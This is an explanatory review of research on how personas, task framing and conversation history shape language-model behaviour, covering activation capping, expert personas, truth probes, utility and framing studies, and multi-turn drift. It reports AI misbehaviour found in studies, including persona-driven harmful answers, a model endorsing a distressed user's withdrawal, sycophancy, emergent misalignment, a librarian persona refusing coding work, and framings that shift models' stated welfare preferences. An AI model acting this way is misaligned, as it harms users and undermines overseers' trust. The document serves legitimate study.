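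*axis* = average activation of the default Assistant − average of the fully played role vectors

Part of this axis exists before post-training. Lu and colleagues took the axis from two post-trained models and used it to *steer* the pre-trained versions, adding a multiple of the vector to their activations as they generated text. When steered towards the Assistant, the pre-trained models completed "My job is to" with more supportive and professional roles, such as therapist and consultant, and fewer religious ones. This supports the claim that post-training selects from existing characters.

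*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) found that the further a persona's activations were from the Assistant's, the less often the Assistant claimed to have written that persona's text, with a correlation of −0.88.

Steering the chat models away from the Assistant made them more likely to take their roles literally. Given a system prompt that made it an economist, Qwen normally answered a question about its origins by naming its developer, Alibaba. After steering, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. The same kind of steering can also produce different characters in models with different weights. Qwen tended to invent a human life, Gemma more often took on nonhuman identities, and Llama did both about equally often.

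### Drift and activation capping

Lu and colleagues tested which conversations move a model along the axis by having other AI models play the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to the Assistant while they helped with coding and writing. They moved away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI, especially when the user disclosed strong emotions or pressed the model to describe its own experience.

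The content of a user's message explained 53–77% of the variance in the model's position on the axis in its next reply, but only about 10% of the variance in how far it had moved since its previous reply. The latest message therefore seems to matter more than the model's previous position, although that message also depends on the conversation so far. The section on conversation history covers other changes in long conversations.

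Moving away from the Assistant also makes harmful answers more likely. Without a persona, the three models gave harmful answers to 0.5–4.5% of a set of harmful questions. When the system prompt assigned a persona likely to comply, such as an extremist, the rate rose to 65–89%. The rate also depends on which persona is assigned. In Qwen, an angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

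*Activation capping* prevents activations from moving too far from the Assistant. At each chosen layer, it changes the activation vector *h* as follows:

*h* ← *h* − *v* × min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

Here *v* is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the position of *h* along it, and *τ* is the lowest position allowed. If *τ* is 5 and the position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2*v* to *h* and the position rises to 5. If the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and *h* doesn't change.

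Lu and colleagues set *τ* near the Assistant's average position and applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful responses to the persona prompts fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. They chose the layers and the cap by comparing results on these tests, so the reduction may be somewhat overstated.

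In one conversation, a simulated user confided in Llama, gradually withdrew from other people and finally spoke of leaving the world behind. Llama's replies endorsed this. When the researchers replayed the user's messages with the cap on, the replies identified signs of serious distress and suggested talking to other people. None of the three models was a frontier model or had been trained to reason, so it is unclear how well the method would work on the strongest models of late 2026.

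A model can also return to its default Assistant persona when nobody wants it to. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes an agent with the persona of a man called Paul. A software fault removed the system prompt whenever the agent resumed work, though the conversation history still contained plenty of information about Paul. In follow-up experiments, the history could maintain the persona for a while, but a single automated status message sometimes brought back the default Assistant. Restoring the system prompt brought back the Paul persona. Information about a character in the context is therefore not always enough to make the model play that character.

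### Expert personas and accuracy

Many prompting guides recommend telling a model that it is an expert. The early evidence was mixed. In 2023, Salewski and colleagues found that personas from the relevant field did better than those from other fields, but Zheng and colleagues tested 162 roles on factual questions and found no reliable benefit. In 2025, Basil and colleagues found no consistent benefit for six models on GPQA Diamond and part of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

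Expert personas can reduce accuracy. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested personas on six models. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the shortest expert personas and 66.3% with the longest. But on one benchmark, a "safety monitor" persona raised the share of attacks a model refused from 53% to 71%.

Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona makes a model focus on following instructions at the expense of recalling facts. They did not test this directly, but the differences between models fit it. The models trained most heavily to follow system prompts lost the most accuracy and gained the most in safety, which is an interaction between weights and context. Two other models had learned to reason by imitating a stronger model, DeepSeek's R1. Almost any persona improved their reasoning and coding scores,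 so the extra text probably mattered more than the persona's expertise.

The largest recent test found that personas had almost no effect on accuracy. Kassis (2026), in *Scientific Agents*, evaluated detailed profiles of scientific professions, typically about 2,500 words long, that Kassis's own company publishes. Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 4,488 science questions under five system prompts. Compared with "You are a helpful assistant", the matching profile changed average accuracy by −0.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.5 to +0.2. Using only the profile's opening sentence, which states the role, made a difference of about 0.1 points. A profile from an unrelated profession did slightly better than the matching one. These results are more credible because the company had reason to hope for different ones.

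The profiles made the model write 1.5 to 2.3 times as many tokens. On 60 bioinformatics problems that required tools, the model solved 47% with the profile and 57% without it, mainly because it ran out of time or tokens more often with the profile. In the first set of runs, 88% of the attempts that finished succeeded, with or without the profile.

Part of the difference between the two studies may come from the models. Kassis used a 2026 model that reasons before it answers, while Hu and colleagues included much older and smaller models, such as Mistral-7B. But in both studies, calling a model an expert did not give it knowledge it lacked.

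Open-ended answers are harder to score. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) found that a general expert persona raised the average score on requests for advice only from 4.38 to 4.39 and lowered the score on conceptual questions by about 0.1. Xiao and colleagues (2026), whom Kassis cites, found that answers from expert personas seemed deeper to an AI judge but were less clear. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) argues that accuracy alone therefore cannot describe what a persona does.

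A persona can also stop a model from doing a task it can do. *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026) told models they were librarians and asked them to write programs. Claude Opus wrote no code in a fifth of cases and added disclaimers to most of its answers. The persona had virtually no effect on GPT-5.5.

Personas can also introduce bias. In 2024, Gupta and colleagues found that models could reject a stereotype when asked directly and still make more reasoning errors when assigned the persona of someone from a stereotyped group. In *Consistent but Biased* (2026), groups of models made clinical decisions led by a chair that had been assigned a persona. The persona made the decisions less noisy but shifted them systematically.

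### The same personality in different situations

A personality prompt can have different effects in different situations. In *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026) prompted agents to show high or low levels of each of the Big Five traits, the standard dimensions psychologists use to describe personality. Each agent had four kinds of conversation with a neutral partner: small talk, a dispute over a refund, a joint decision about which artworks to save from a fire, and comforting someone.

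Extraverted agents reached agreement in 80% of the conversations about artworks, compared with 40% for introverted ones. In the refund dispute, extraverted agents reached agreement in 10% of conversations and introverted ones in 20%. But every rate in the study is a multiple of 10%, which suggests about ten conversations per condition, so this reversal may be due to a single conversation. The effect of the situation is much clearer. Averaged over all the personality prompts, the agents reached agreement in 65% of the conversations about artworks and 7% of the disputes. Because so few disputes ended in agreement, personality could make little difference to the rate there.

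The effect on vocabulary hardly depended on the situation. Agreeable agents scored 10.3 or 10.4 for positive emotional words in all four settings, and disagreeable ones scored 4.6 or 4.7. Han and colleagues compare their results to Whole Trait Theory, which holds that a person's trait is a stable average around which behaviour varies with circumstances. The vocabulary scores fit the idea of a stable average, but ten conversations are too few to establish how behaviour varies around it.

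Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026), in *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, had GPT-5.2 hold 1,080 conversations in English, varying the personality prompt, the agent's role (chat partner, salesperson or customer) and its style (unspecified, emotional or rational). Another model then rated the agent's personality from its words. The table shows each factor's estimated share of the variance in these ratings. For each trait, the analysis compares a prompt that requests a high level of the trait with one that doesn't mention personality.

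| Trait in the ratings | Personality prompt | Role | Style | Largest interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 31% | 25% | 4% | personality × role, 14% |
| Conscientiousness | 7% | 9% | 41% | role × style, 7% |
| Extraversion | 21% | 19% | 27% | role × style, 3% |
| Agreeableness | 12% | 7% | 40% | personality × style, 3% |
| Neuroticism | 68% | 8% | 5% | personality × role, 4% |

Telling an agent to write rationally made it seem far more conscientious than telling it to be conscientious did. The small interactions for neuroticism may partly reflect the limits of the scale, since in ordinary chat the neurotic agents received the highest possible rating whatever their style. These shares of variance describe only variation within the context, because the weights never changed. A study with several models could show whether the same instructions have the same effects with other weights.

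### Role-play and internal representations of truth

A model playing Darwin may assert that a "luminiferous aether" carries light waves. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used *truth probes* to investigate whether the model represents such a claim as true or only writes what Darwin would have written. A probe is a simple statistical model that learns to predict something from another model's activations. They recorded the activations of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B at the last token of 800 true and 800 false statements, and trained the probe to tell the two groups apart. The probe could then score new statements on a scale where false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1.

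For each of 15 historical personas, they wrote false statements that the person would probably have believed and others on the same topics that the person would have rejected. They then induced the personas in several ways, from a system prompt to further training, and compared the scores.

With a system prompt alone, Llama identified itself as the character every time. Probe scores fell less for false claims the character would have accepted than for false claims the character would have rejected, but the accepted claims still did not reach the range of true statements. Nor did they after training on 300 answers in character, which raised the scores of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05, from about 0.38 to 0.43. Claims that both the character and modern readers would accept scored 0.86. The false beliefs probably started as high as 0.38 because an outdated theory is more plausible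 than an obvious falsehood.

Two other kinds of training had larger effects. One, Open Character Training, teaches a model a written description of a character's voice and worldview, then trains it on reflections in that character. The other trained models on bad medical advice, which made them emergently misaligned. The researchers also tested how firmly each model held a false claim. They had it assert the claim, then told it that many experts disagreed and asked whether it was sure. Another question tested whether it would reason from the claim. The table gives the results for Llama.

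| Method | Rise in probe score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row is not strictly comparable with the others because its probe score covers statements that deny or endorse historical atrocities, while the other rows cover outdated beliefs. Models with only a system prompt defended their character's false beliefs even less often than the models in the first row did. Models often stayed in character when they withdrew a claim, so dropping the role does not fully explain the low rates.

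Probes may detect how coherent or likely a statement is, rather than whether the model treats it as true. Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probe on plain text and used it in chats, where it worked well in Llama's later layers but no better than chance in some earlier ones. They placed each statement in the user's message, so their main results show how the model processes a claim it reads, rather than one it makes in character. The results were similar when they moved the statements to the model's own turn.

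The behavioural tests provide some independent support. Statements with a probe score one standard deviation above average were defended about 27% of the time, compared with 7% for those one standard deviation below. But the correlation is only 0.21, so a probe score poorly predicts how a model will respond to any single challenge.

### How far an assigned identity reaches

An identity may also change a model's answers about the world. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave eight models two surveys under one-sentence system prompts. The first survey asks whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. Telling a model that it was an AI agent or a philosopher had no effect on these answers, and calling it a tax accountant had a small effect. The second covers more specific views on morality, authority and human nature, and those answers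 changed more. The largest changes came from the persona of an accountant who helps clients evade taxes. Oddly, this persona also made the models refuse many more requests, including harmless ones.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues conclude that a model's basic beliefs about the world lie deeper than its persona. A simpler explanation is that being an accountant gives a model no reason to change its mind about whether the world is enticing. When the researchers used a 171-word prompt about mindfulness and boundless care, the models did rate the world as safer and more alive. How much a context changes an answer may therefore depend on whether it is relevant to the question. (The section on personality tests asks how far such surveys measure anything stable.)

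System prompts most strongly affect a model's style, self-description and willingness to help or refuse. They have much less effect on its factual knowledge and, as far as probes can measure, on its internal representation of truth. Training can change that representation more, so a persona trained into the weights may change the model more deeply than the same persona given in the context. If a company tests a chatbot before adding a persona through a system prompt, the knowledge results are therefore more likely to hold than the safety results. The company should repeat the safety test with the exact system prompt and model that its customers will use.

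## Task framing and stated values

A user who tells a model to play Darwin is openly asking it to answer as someone else. Most requests instead embed a question in a larger job, such as writing a news article or a school essay, and leave the model to work out what the job requires. If a model has values of its own, this *task framing* should not affect them much.

### Utilities from forced choices

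In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argued that language models have coherent values, and that these become more coherent as models grow. They wrote 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as a reply.

This format, called forced choice, avoids survey questions and rating scales, which give unstable results. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) asked twelve models ten questions from an international survey of values, such as whether abortion is justifiable. They changed the wording and tone of the system prompt and, separately, the random seed. In 49 of 117 combinations of model and question, the standard deviations from these two sources added up to more than the standard deviation between models.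 Adding them overstates the noise somewhat, because independent errors partly cancel. But a change of tone alone moved Mistral-7B about as far on a map of world cultures as some countries are from each other.

To turn forced choices into numbers, Mazeika and colleagues used a model that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone introduced in 1927. It gives each outcome a *utility*, which varies randomly around an average *μ* with variance *σ*². The language model is assumed to choose whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment, so

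*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)))

where Φ(*d*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *d*. If the averages are 1.5 and 0.5 and both variances are 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose *x* 84% of the time.

Fitting means finding the averages and variances that best match the observed choices. This works poorly if a model favours *x* over *y*, *y* over *z*, and *z* over *x*, because no set of averages fits all three. In the largest models, the probability of such a cycle was below 1%. The fitted utilities also predicted larger models' choices more accurately.

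Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the outcomes in both orders. When a model had no clear preference, it often chose the same letter either way. GPT-4o tended towards "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards "B". They interpret this as a learned way of expressing indifference, but a small bias towards one letter may be enough to explain it, since such a bias decides the answer whenever the outcomes are nearly tied. Under either explanation, averaging over the two orders cancels the bias.

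Their most widely discussed results were *exchange rates*. For each good *X*, such as lives saved in a particular country, they fitted a curve to the utility of different quantities *N*:

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

"Utility Engineering" (Mazeika et al., 2025) calculated how much of one good had the same utility as a given amount of another. For GPT-4o, about ten lives in the United States were worth one life in Japan.

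The logarithm makes these rates sensitive to small changes in utility. Suppose *a* is 0.5 for both countries and *b* is 1.15 higher for Japan. One Japanese life then equals *N* American lives when 0.5 ln *N* = 1.15, so *N* is about 10. If the difference in *b* fell to 0.8, *N* would be about 5.

Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed highly correlated under every prompt change they tested. They translated the questions into six other languages, altered punctuation and spacing, added typos, reworded the question, and relabelled the options, for example as "Red" and "Blue". They also placed the question after long records of software work.

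None of these changes gave the model a new reason to choose differently. The correlations can also stay high even if a model reorders many similar outcomes, because the full set includes outcomes as different as a kayak and an asteroid strike. A more meaningful change, telling Llama 3.3 70B that it was a particular politician, had a much larger effect. The model's utilities as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump.

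### The same choices in five framings

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested prompt changes larger than a typo but smaller than a new identity. They collected over 1.2 million choices from five models under five framings: a neutral question, a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a vlog script. A line before the question named the task, and a line after it told the model to do the task and state its choice. The model could write up to 768 tokens before stating its choice.

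In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits. Four were subjective, such as which country has better "vibes", and two, life expectancy and democracy, were more factual. For each model and trait, Trhlik and colleagues compared every pair of framings, which gave 300 comparisons. The models' choices differed significantly in 37% of them, compared with about 5% expected by chance alone.

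The researchers also tested smaller changes on Llama 3.3 70B. Changing the framing made a significant difference in 37% of comparisons, paraphrasing the lines that set up the task in 10%, and changing the temperature in 5%, which is no more than expected by chance.

Changes in rank are a better measure of the size of the effects than these percentages, because even a tiny difference becomes statistically significant with enough repeats. Paraphrasing moved a country by an average of 0.36 places out of 15, while changing the framing moved it by 1.03 places on the subjective traits. The paraphrasing average also includes the factual traits, where ranks moved less, so the difference on subjective traits alone is somewhat smaller. Each framing had only one alternative wording, so other paraphrases might have larger effects.

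Kerche and colleagues had found that GPT-4o-mini favoured countries in the Global North. Llama 3.3 70B also favoured them on subjective traits, ranking them an average of 2.7 places above southern countries in the neutral framing but only 0.7 places above in the vlog. Each of the five models leaned further north than its own average in the neutral framing and further south in the vlog.

This shared shift is a context effect, so an evaluator who uses only the neutral framing may rank models roughly correctly on this bias but overestimate how much each one favours the north.

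The second experiment repeated the work on utilities, using 50 outcomes. The overall ranking of outcomes was stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between framings, but 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of framings.

Both results can be true because the list includes extremes such as nuclear war and a cure for Alzheimer's disease, which stay far apart in any framing. Most of the movement is among outcomes ranked closer together, such as preventing a death in one region or another. The 60.8% also includes every outcome that changed in at least one of the ten pairs of framings. Only 21.9% of the individual comparisons were significant, and the average shift was 2.5 places out of 50.

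Some of these shifts still matter for safety. For six of seven world regions in the school essay framing, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from copying and modifying itself above preventing one human death. It did so for two regions in the vlog framing and for none in the others. A researcher who used only the school essay would report a surprising value that the model rarely expressed in the other framings.

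| Model | Country comparisons that differed | Utility comparisons that differed | Average change in utility rank | Median exchange-rate factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 12% | 2.7 places | 1.69 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37% | 17% | 1.5 places | 2.15 |
| Qwen3 30B | 35% | 29% | 3.0 places | 2.33 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 33% | 18% | 2.9 places | 2.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55% | 33% | 2.6 places | 3.68 |

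Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the five models, had the largest number of significant differences, although larger models tend to be less sensitive to prompt layout. A more capable model may be better at recognising what suits a Reddit post or a school essay. But Claude's outcomes moved no further on average than those of Llama 3.1 8B, which had the fewest significant differences. Claude's answers probably varied less between repeats, which makes a shift of the same size easier to detect. Some of Llama's movement is presumably noise, so Claude may still be more sensitive, but by less than the percentages indicate.

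Trhlik and colleagues also had nine models write freely on 100 topics in the same five framings, and used software to score the texts for emotions and personality traits. On average, the model accounted for 40% of the variance in these scores, the framing for 40%, and their interaction for 20%. But the scores varied very little, typically differing from those of a reference text by only 0.3 percentage points.

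### What the exchange rates measure

The last column of the table uses "exchange rate" differently from how Mazeika and colleagues use it. Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to zero and divided one outcome's utility by another's. If preventing a death has a utility of 3 and receiving a million dollars has a utility of 1.5, the exchange rate is 2, so the model values preventing the death twice as much as the money. If the utilities are 3 and 1 when the choice is framed as a Reddit post, the rate is 3, which is 1.5 times the rate under the first framing.

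For each pair of outcomes, the researchers divided the highest rate among the five framings by the lowest. The median ratio between these extremes was 2.47, averaged over the five models, while the typical ratio between two framings was 1.55.

A ratio of utilities is unstable when its denominator is close to zero. If the utility of receiving one dollar rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the exchange rate between preventing a death and receiving the dollar falls from 30 to 10, a factor of 3. The same increase in the utility of receiving a million dollars, from 1.5 to 1.7, changes the rate by a factor of only 1.13. This instability probably explains much of the variation in the most extreme tenth of pairs, whose rates differed by a factor of about 22 or more.

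Near-zero utilities don't explain all the variation, because the rate between saving human life and receiving a million or a hundred million dollars still varied by a factor of about 1.9. The experiment doesn't show how many lives in one country a model would trade for one in another, because its outcomes involved only one death or one year of healthy life in each region, which gave no curve from which to calculate a rate. The experiment did not include GPT-4o, so that model's ten-to-one rate between American and Japanese lives has not been tested this way.

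Letting the models write before choosing also affected the results. When Qwen3 30B had to answer immediately, as in the original utility study, its median factor fell from 2.33 to 1.36. But in the country experiment, removing the reasoning gave Llama 3.3 70B more significant comparisons, 41 out of 60 instead of 22, partly because its answers became more consistent. Framing therefore has an effect even when a model can't write the article or post first, although writing can enlarge some of its effects.

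### A changed preference or a changed guess

Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they do not separate a change in a model's preferences from a change in its guess about what the user expects. In the Reddit framing, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked owing money higher than it did elsewhere and looked more favourably on a crash in house prices. It might have come to value these outcomes more, or it might have judged that a contrarian argument suits Reddit. When people write for an audience, they also say things they would not choose for themselves.

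The vlog framing is particularly ambiguous because the model writes a first-person script for the user to perform. In a line such as "I prefer Brazil", "I" refers to the user. The framing is therefore close to a persona, although the researchers chose task framings partly to avoid telling the model to act as someone else.

To separate the two explanations, one could let the model finish the post and then ask which outcome it would choose outside the post. If it returned to the answer it gave under the neutral framing, the post would look more like a performance. This distinction matters much more for predicting what an agent would do with real power over the outcomes than it does for someone reading a news article, who is exposed to its bias whatever the cause.

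A change in choice doesn't always mean a change in values. Someone who buys nicer chocolates for a birthday than for an ordinary Tuesday has the same tastes on both days. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), describing a purchase as a special treat instead of a normal purchase more than tripled how often models chose the premium version of a product, and paying with a gift card instead of from a bank account raised the rate by 36%. Every model shifted in the same direction as people do.

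The neutral framing is also a context, so there is no obvious reason to treat its results as a model's true values and the rest as distortions. Only the Reddit framing differed more from the others, and the models' reasoning in the neutral framing was fairly formal and used words such as "perhaps" unusually often. Averaging over the framings would not settle what a model's true values are, because the average depends on how much weight each framing gets, just as heritability depends on the mix of environments.

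### Whether stated preferences guide behaviour

A coherent ranking would be more worrying if a model acted on it. Mazeika and colleagues found some evidence that models do, using open-ended questions such as which painting to save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. But these answers are still stated choices, so they don't show that the utilities motivate anything other than what the models say.

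Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested motivation more directly. They first reproduced the coherent rankings in seven newer models, where the fitted utilities predicted an average of 94% of held-out choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations as competition entries. They told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won, and they chose outcomes that were either high or low in that model's own ranking.

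A panel of AI judges compared the two versions without seeing the promised outcomes. Excluding ties, the version with the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% interval: 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement.

The tasks left room for better work. Adding an appeal to try hard produced the better version 77% of the time, and calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" did so 61% of the time. Promising to fund something harmful made the work worse, so the consequences had some effect. But many of the pairs in the main test involved saving the lives of different groups, and a model could rank one group higher without having any reason to write a worse essay for the other. The result is therefore stronger evidence that these rankings are not general motives than that they have no influence.

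Other kinds of behaviour match stated preferences to different degrees. Zhou and Ackerman describe work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared answers to direct questions with choices in the final round of economic games, when models had no later moves to plan for. Preferences fitted to the answers did not reliably predict the outcomes of the games, and the most consistent mismatch was in the money the model earned for itself.

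### Preference tests on Claude Mythos Preview

Developers have begun to test for framing effects themselves. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a test in which the model repeatedly chose which of two tasks to complete, from a set of 3,600. Most changes to the framing, such as asking which task seemed most enjoyable, gave rankings with correlations between 0.73 and 0.89. Asking which task was most helpful gave a ranking with a correlation of only 0.48 with the model's preferences. Because helpfulness is a different question from preference, the low figure suggests that the model distinguishes what it would choose from what would help most.

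In another test, the model had to say whether it would rather give a user a small amount of help or have Anthropic make a change for its welfare, such as letting it form lasting relationships. Each question appeared 30 times with different wordings and orders, and the model's answer differed from its majority answer only 8% of the time, though larger changes to the framing had a much greater effect.

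| Framing | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 59% | 47% | 40% |
| Question from the "model welfare team" | 83% | 80% | 45% |
| Note that training may make models undervalue their welfare | 91% | 90% | 57% |

The percentages show how often each model chose the change for its own welfare. (One sentence in the card swaps the last two figures for Mythos Preview, but the order here matches the rest of the text and the other models.) Both additions to the prompt hint at the answer the questioner might want, so these results also mix the models' preferences with their guesses about what the questioner expects.

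The models keep the same order in every framing, so their reaction norms do not cross, but the norms are far from parallel. Mentioning the welfare team raises the figure by 33 points for Opus 4.6 and by only 5 for Sonnet 4.6, so two models that look similar under the neutral question look very different under this framing. According to *fable and mythos model welfare*, a commentary on the later Mythos 5, that model's answers in welfare interviews were reasonably robust to framing, though less so than those of Opus 4.8.

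### Rewording tests of honesty, persuasion and sycophancy

Tests for dangerous or dishonest behaviour may be just as sensitive to framing as questions about values. In mid-2026, a team on an AI safety training course spent five days rewording three such tests, which measured honesty, attempts to persuade users of harmful ideas, and sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear). The team gave 14 models 26 variations of each prompt, including typos, changes of tone and hypothetical framings.

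Most effects were inconsistent. A variation that made one model look worse on one test often had no effect, or the opposite effect, on another model or test. Larger changes in wording did not reliably have larger effects than typos, and more capable models were not consistently more stable. On the sycophancy test, rewording the prompt changed most models' scores more than repeating the original prompt did. The evidence for this was weaker on the other two tests.

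Presenting a situation as hypothetical increased sycophancy, which was the clearest pattern. The increase was smaller in more capable models, though a few weak Llama models accounted for much of that trend. A hypothetical framing may also change the right answer, because agreeing with someone's plan in an imagined case is less serious than encouraging them to carry it out.

The study was too small to settle much. It used only two original prompts for honesty, two for persuasion and three for sycophancy, and ran each variation four times. For honesty, that gives eight answers per model and variation. If a model is honest half the time, the standard error is about 18 percentage points, so noise could easily hide a large effect or look like one. With 26 variations and three tests, a few results would also be likely to appear significant by chance.

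Many scores were already near the minimum or maximum, so they could move very little in one direction. GPT-4o-mini wrote the variations and other models scored the answers, so some of the differences may come from altered meanings or inconsistent judging. The increase in sycophancy under the hypothetical framing may be limited to the three situations the team tested.

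## Conversation history, other agents and signs of being tested

In the experiments on layout, personas and task framing, someone other than the model usually wrote the context. In a conversation, the model writes much of the context itself, so its weights influence its later behaviour both directly and through the text it has already written.

### A context that the model helps to write

The equivalent in living things is called *gene–environment correlation*. It is about which environments an organism encounters, while interaction is about how the organism responds to them (Plomin, 2014, *Genotype-Environment Correlation in the Era of DNA*). In 1977, Plomin and two colleagues described three kinds. The passive kind arises when parents give a child both musical genes and a house full of instruments. In the reactive kind, other people respond to inherited traits, as when a cheerful baby gets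 more attention. In the active kind, the child chooses an environment, such as by joining an orchestra. Plomin cites a review of 55 studies in which measures of people's environments had an average heritability of 27%.

Language models have counterparts to all three. A company may supply a model together with a system prompt, a curt reply may provoke a curt message from the user, and a model with a search tool chooses which documents to add to its context.

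These correlations can make a small genetic difference look large. *Heritability Estimates Versus Large Environmental Effects* (Flynn and Dickens, 2001) gives the example of a child who is slightly taller and quicker than average. She enjoys basketball more, so she practises more, gets picked for the team, receives coaching and ends up far better than her classmates. An identical twin raised elsewhere would probably do the same, so a twin study would count the effects of practice and coaching as genetic. Some twin researchers accept this. Bouchard and colleagues, quoted in *A Critical Assessment of the Equal-Environment Assumption of the Twin Method*, write that "the impact of these experiences is counted as genetic influence".

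A simple formula shows how the same thing could happen in a conversation. Let *x*(*t*) be how strongly a model shows some behaviour in its reply at turn *t*, and suppose that

*x*(*t*) = *w* + *b* × *x*(*t* − 1)

where *w* is the push from the weights and *b* is how much of the previous reply's behaviour carries over. If *w* is 1, *b* is 0.5 and the conversation starts from zero, the first replies score 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and later ones approach *w*/(1 − *b*), which is 2. The conversation has doubled the effect of the weights. By contrast, a chance push of 1 in the first reply adds only 0.5 to the second and 0.25 to the third. The weights push in the same direction at every turn, while the chance event happens once. Flynn and Dickens make the same point about genes, which stay with a person for life while most environmental advantages come and go.

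Early chance differences can still have lasting effects if *b* is above 1, because each difference then grows, or if they lead to a reply that takes the conversation in a different direction.

The feedback also means that the weights' effect has two reasonable estimates. If *w* is 1 for one model and 2 for another, their behaviour differs by 1 when a researcher gives both the same history, but by 2 after each has had a long conversation of its own, which makes the variance between them four times as large. The larger estimate better predicts what users will encounter, while the smaller one shows how much of the difference would remain if a developer controlled the history. John Loehlin, one of Plomin's co-authors in 1977, thought the distinction mattered for genes too, because changing how parents behave is very different from altering the chemistry of a child's cells, even if the result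 would be the same.

Adoption helps to separate the effects of genes and environment in people, because adoptive parents don't share the child's genes. If passive gene–environment correlation inflates the heritability of education, heritability should be lower among adopted people. *Comparison of Adopted and Nonadopted Individuals Reveals Gene–Environment Interplay for Education* tests this prediction. A researcher can do something similar with a language model by giving it a conversation history it didn't write.

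Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, let the feedback run freely. They had two copies of the same model debate each of 20 controversial topics, usually for 20 turns, and used software to turn each reply into a vector representing its content and style. Different models' replies started close together on average and then moved apart towards end points typical of each model. Repeating some of the debates with new random seeds led to similar end points. (Their main score for how distinct the end points are is weaker evidence. They treat any value above 1 as a sign of separation, but two groups of points with the same centre and the same spread would score 2, and seven of the eight models scored between 1.5 and 2.4.)

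When two different models debated, each became more like the other, but not equally. Claude Haiku 4.5 drew its partners towards its own habits, such as commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano changed easily. Ko and Geiping also describe a 2025 report from Anthropic that in over 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4, the copies went from discussing philosophy to thanking each other and finally to exchanging symbols.

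### Getting lost in a conversation

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a user reveals a task gradually. In one problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long it will take him to have 60. In the gradual version, the user first asks only how long it will be before the boy is ready for a snowball fight, then supplies the details over four more messages.

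The researchers split 600 instructions into separate details. The instructions covered six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and school mathematics. Another model played the user and revealed at most one detail per message. Fifteen models attempted every instruction ten times in each format, and their scores were on average 39% lower when the details came gradually than when the full instruction came at once. When the researchers put the same details into a single message as a list, the models kept 95% of their original scores, so the new wording explains little of the loss.

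The models mostly kept their ability to do the tasks but became less reliable. Laban and colleagues compared each model's good runs (the 90th percentile of its scores on an instruction) with its bad runs (the 10th percentile). Good runs scored only 16% lower in the gradual format, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. The models often guessed at missing details, proposed a full answer too early and then relied on it even after the user gave information that contradicted it.

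Setting the temperature to zero reduced the gap between GPT-4o's good and bad runs to 3 points when the whole instruction came at once. When it came gradually, the gap was still about 30 points, even with the simulated user also at temperature zero. This is good evidence that small early differences can grow. Numerical noise, which rarely matters in a short answer, can apparently change an early guess and therefore the rest of the conversation.

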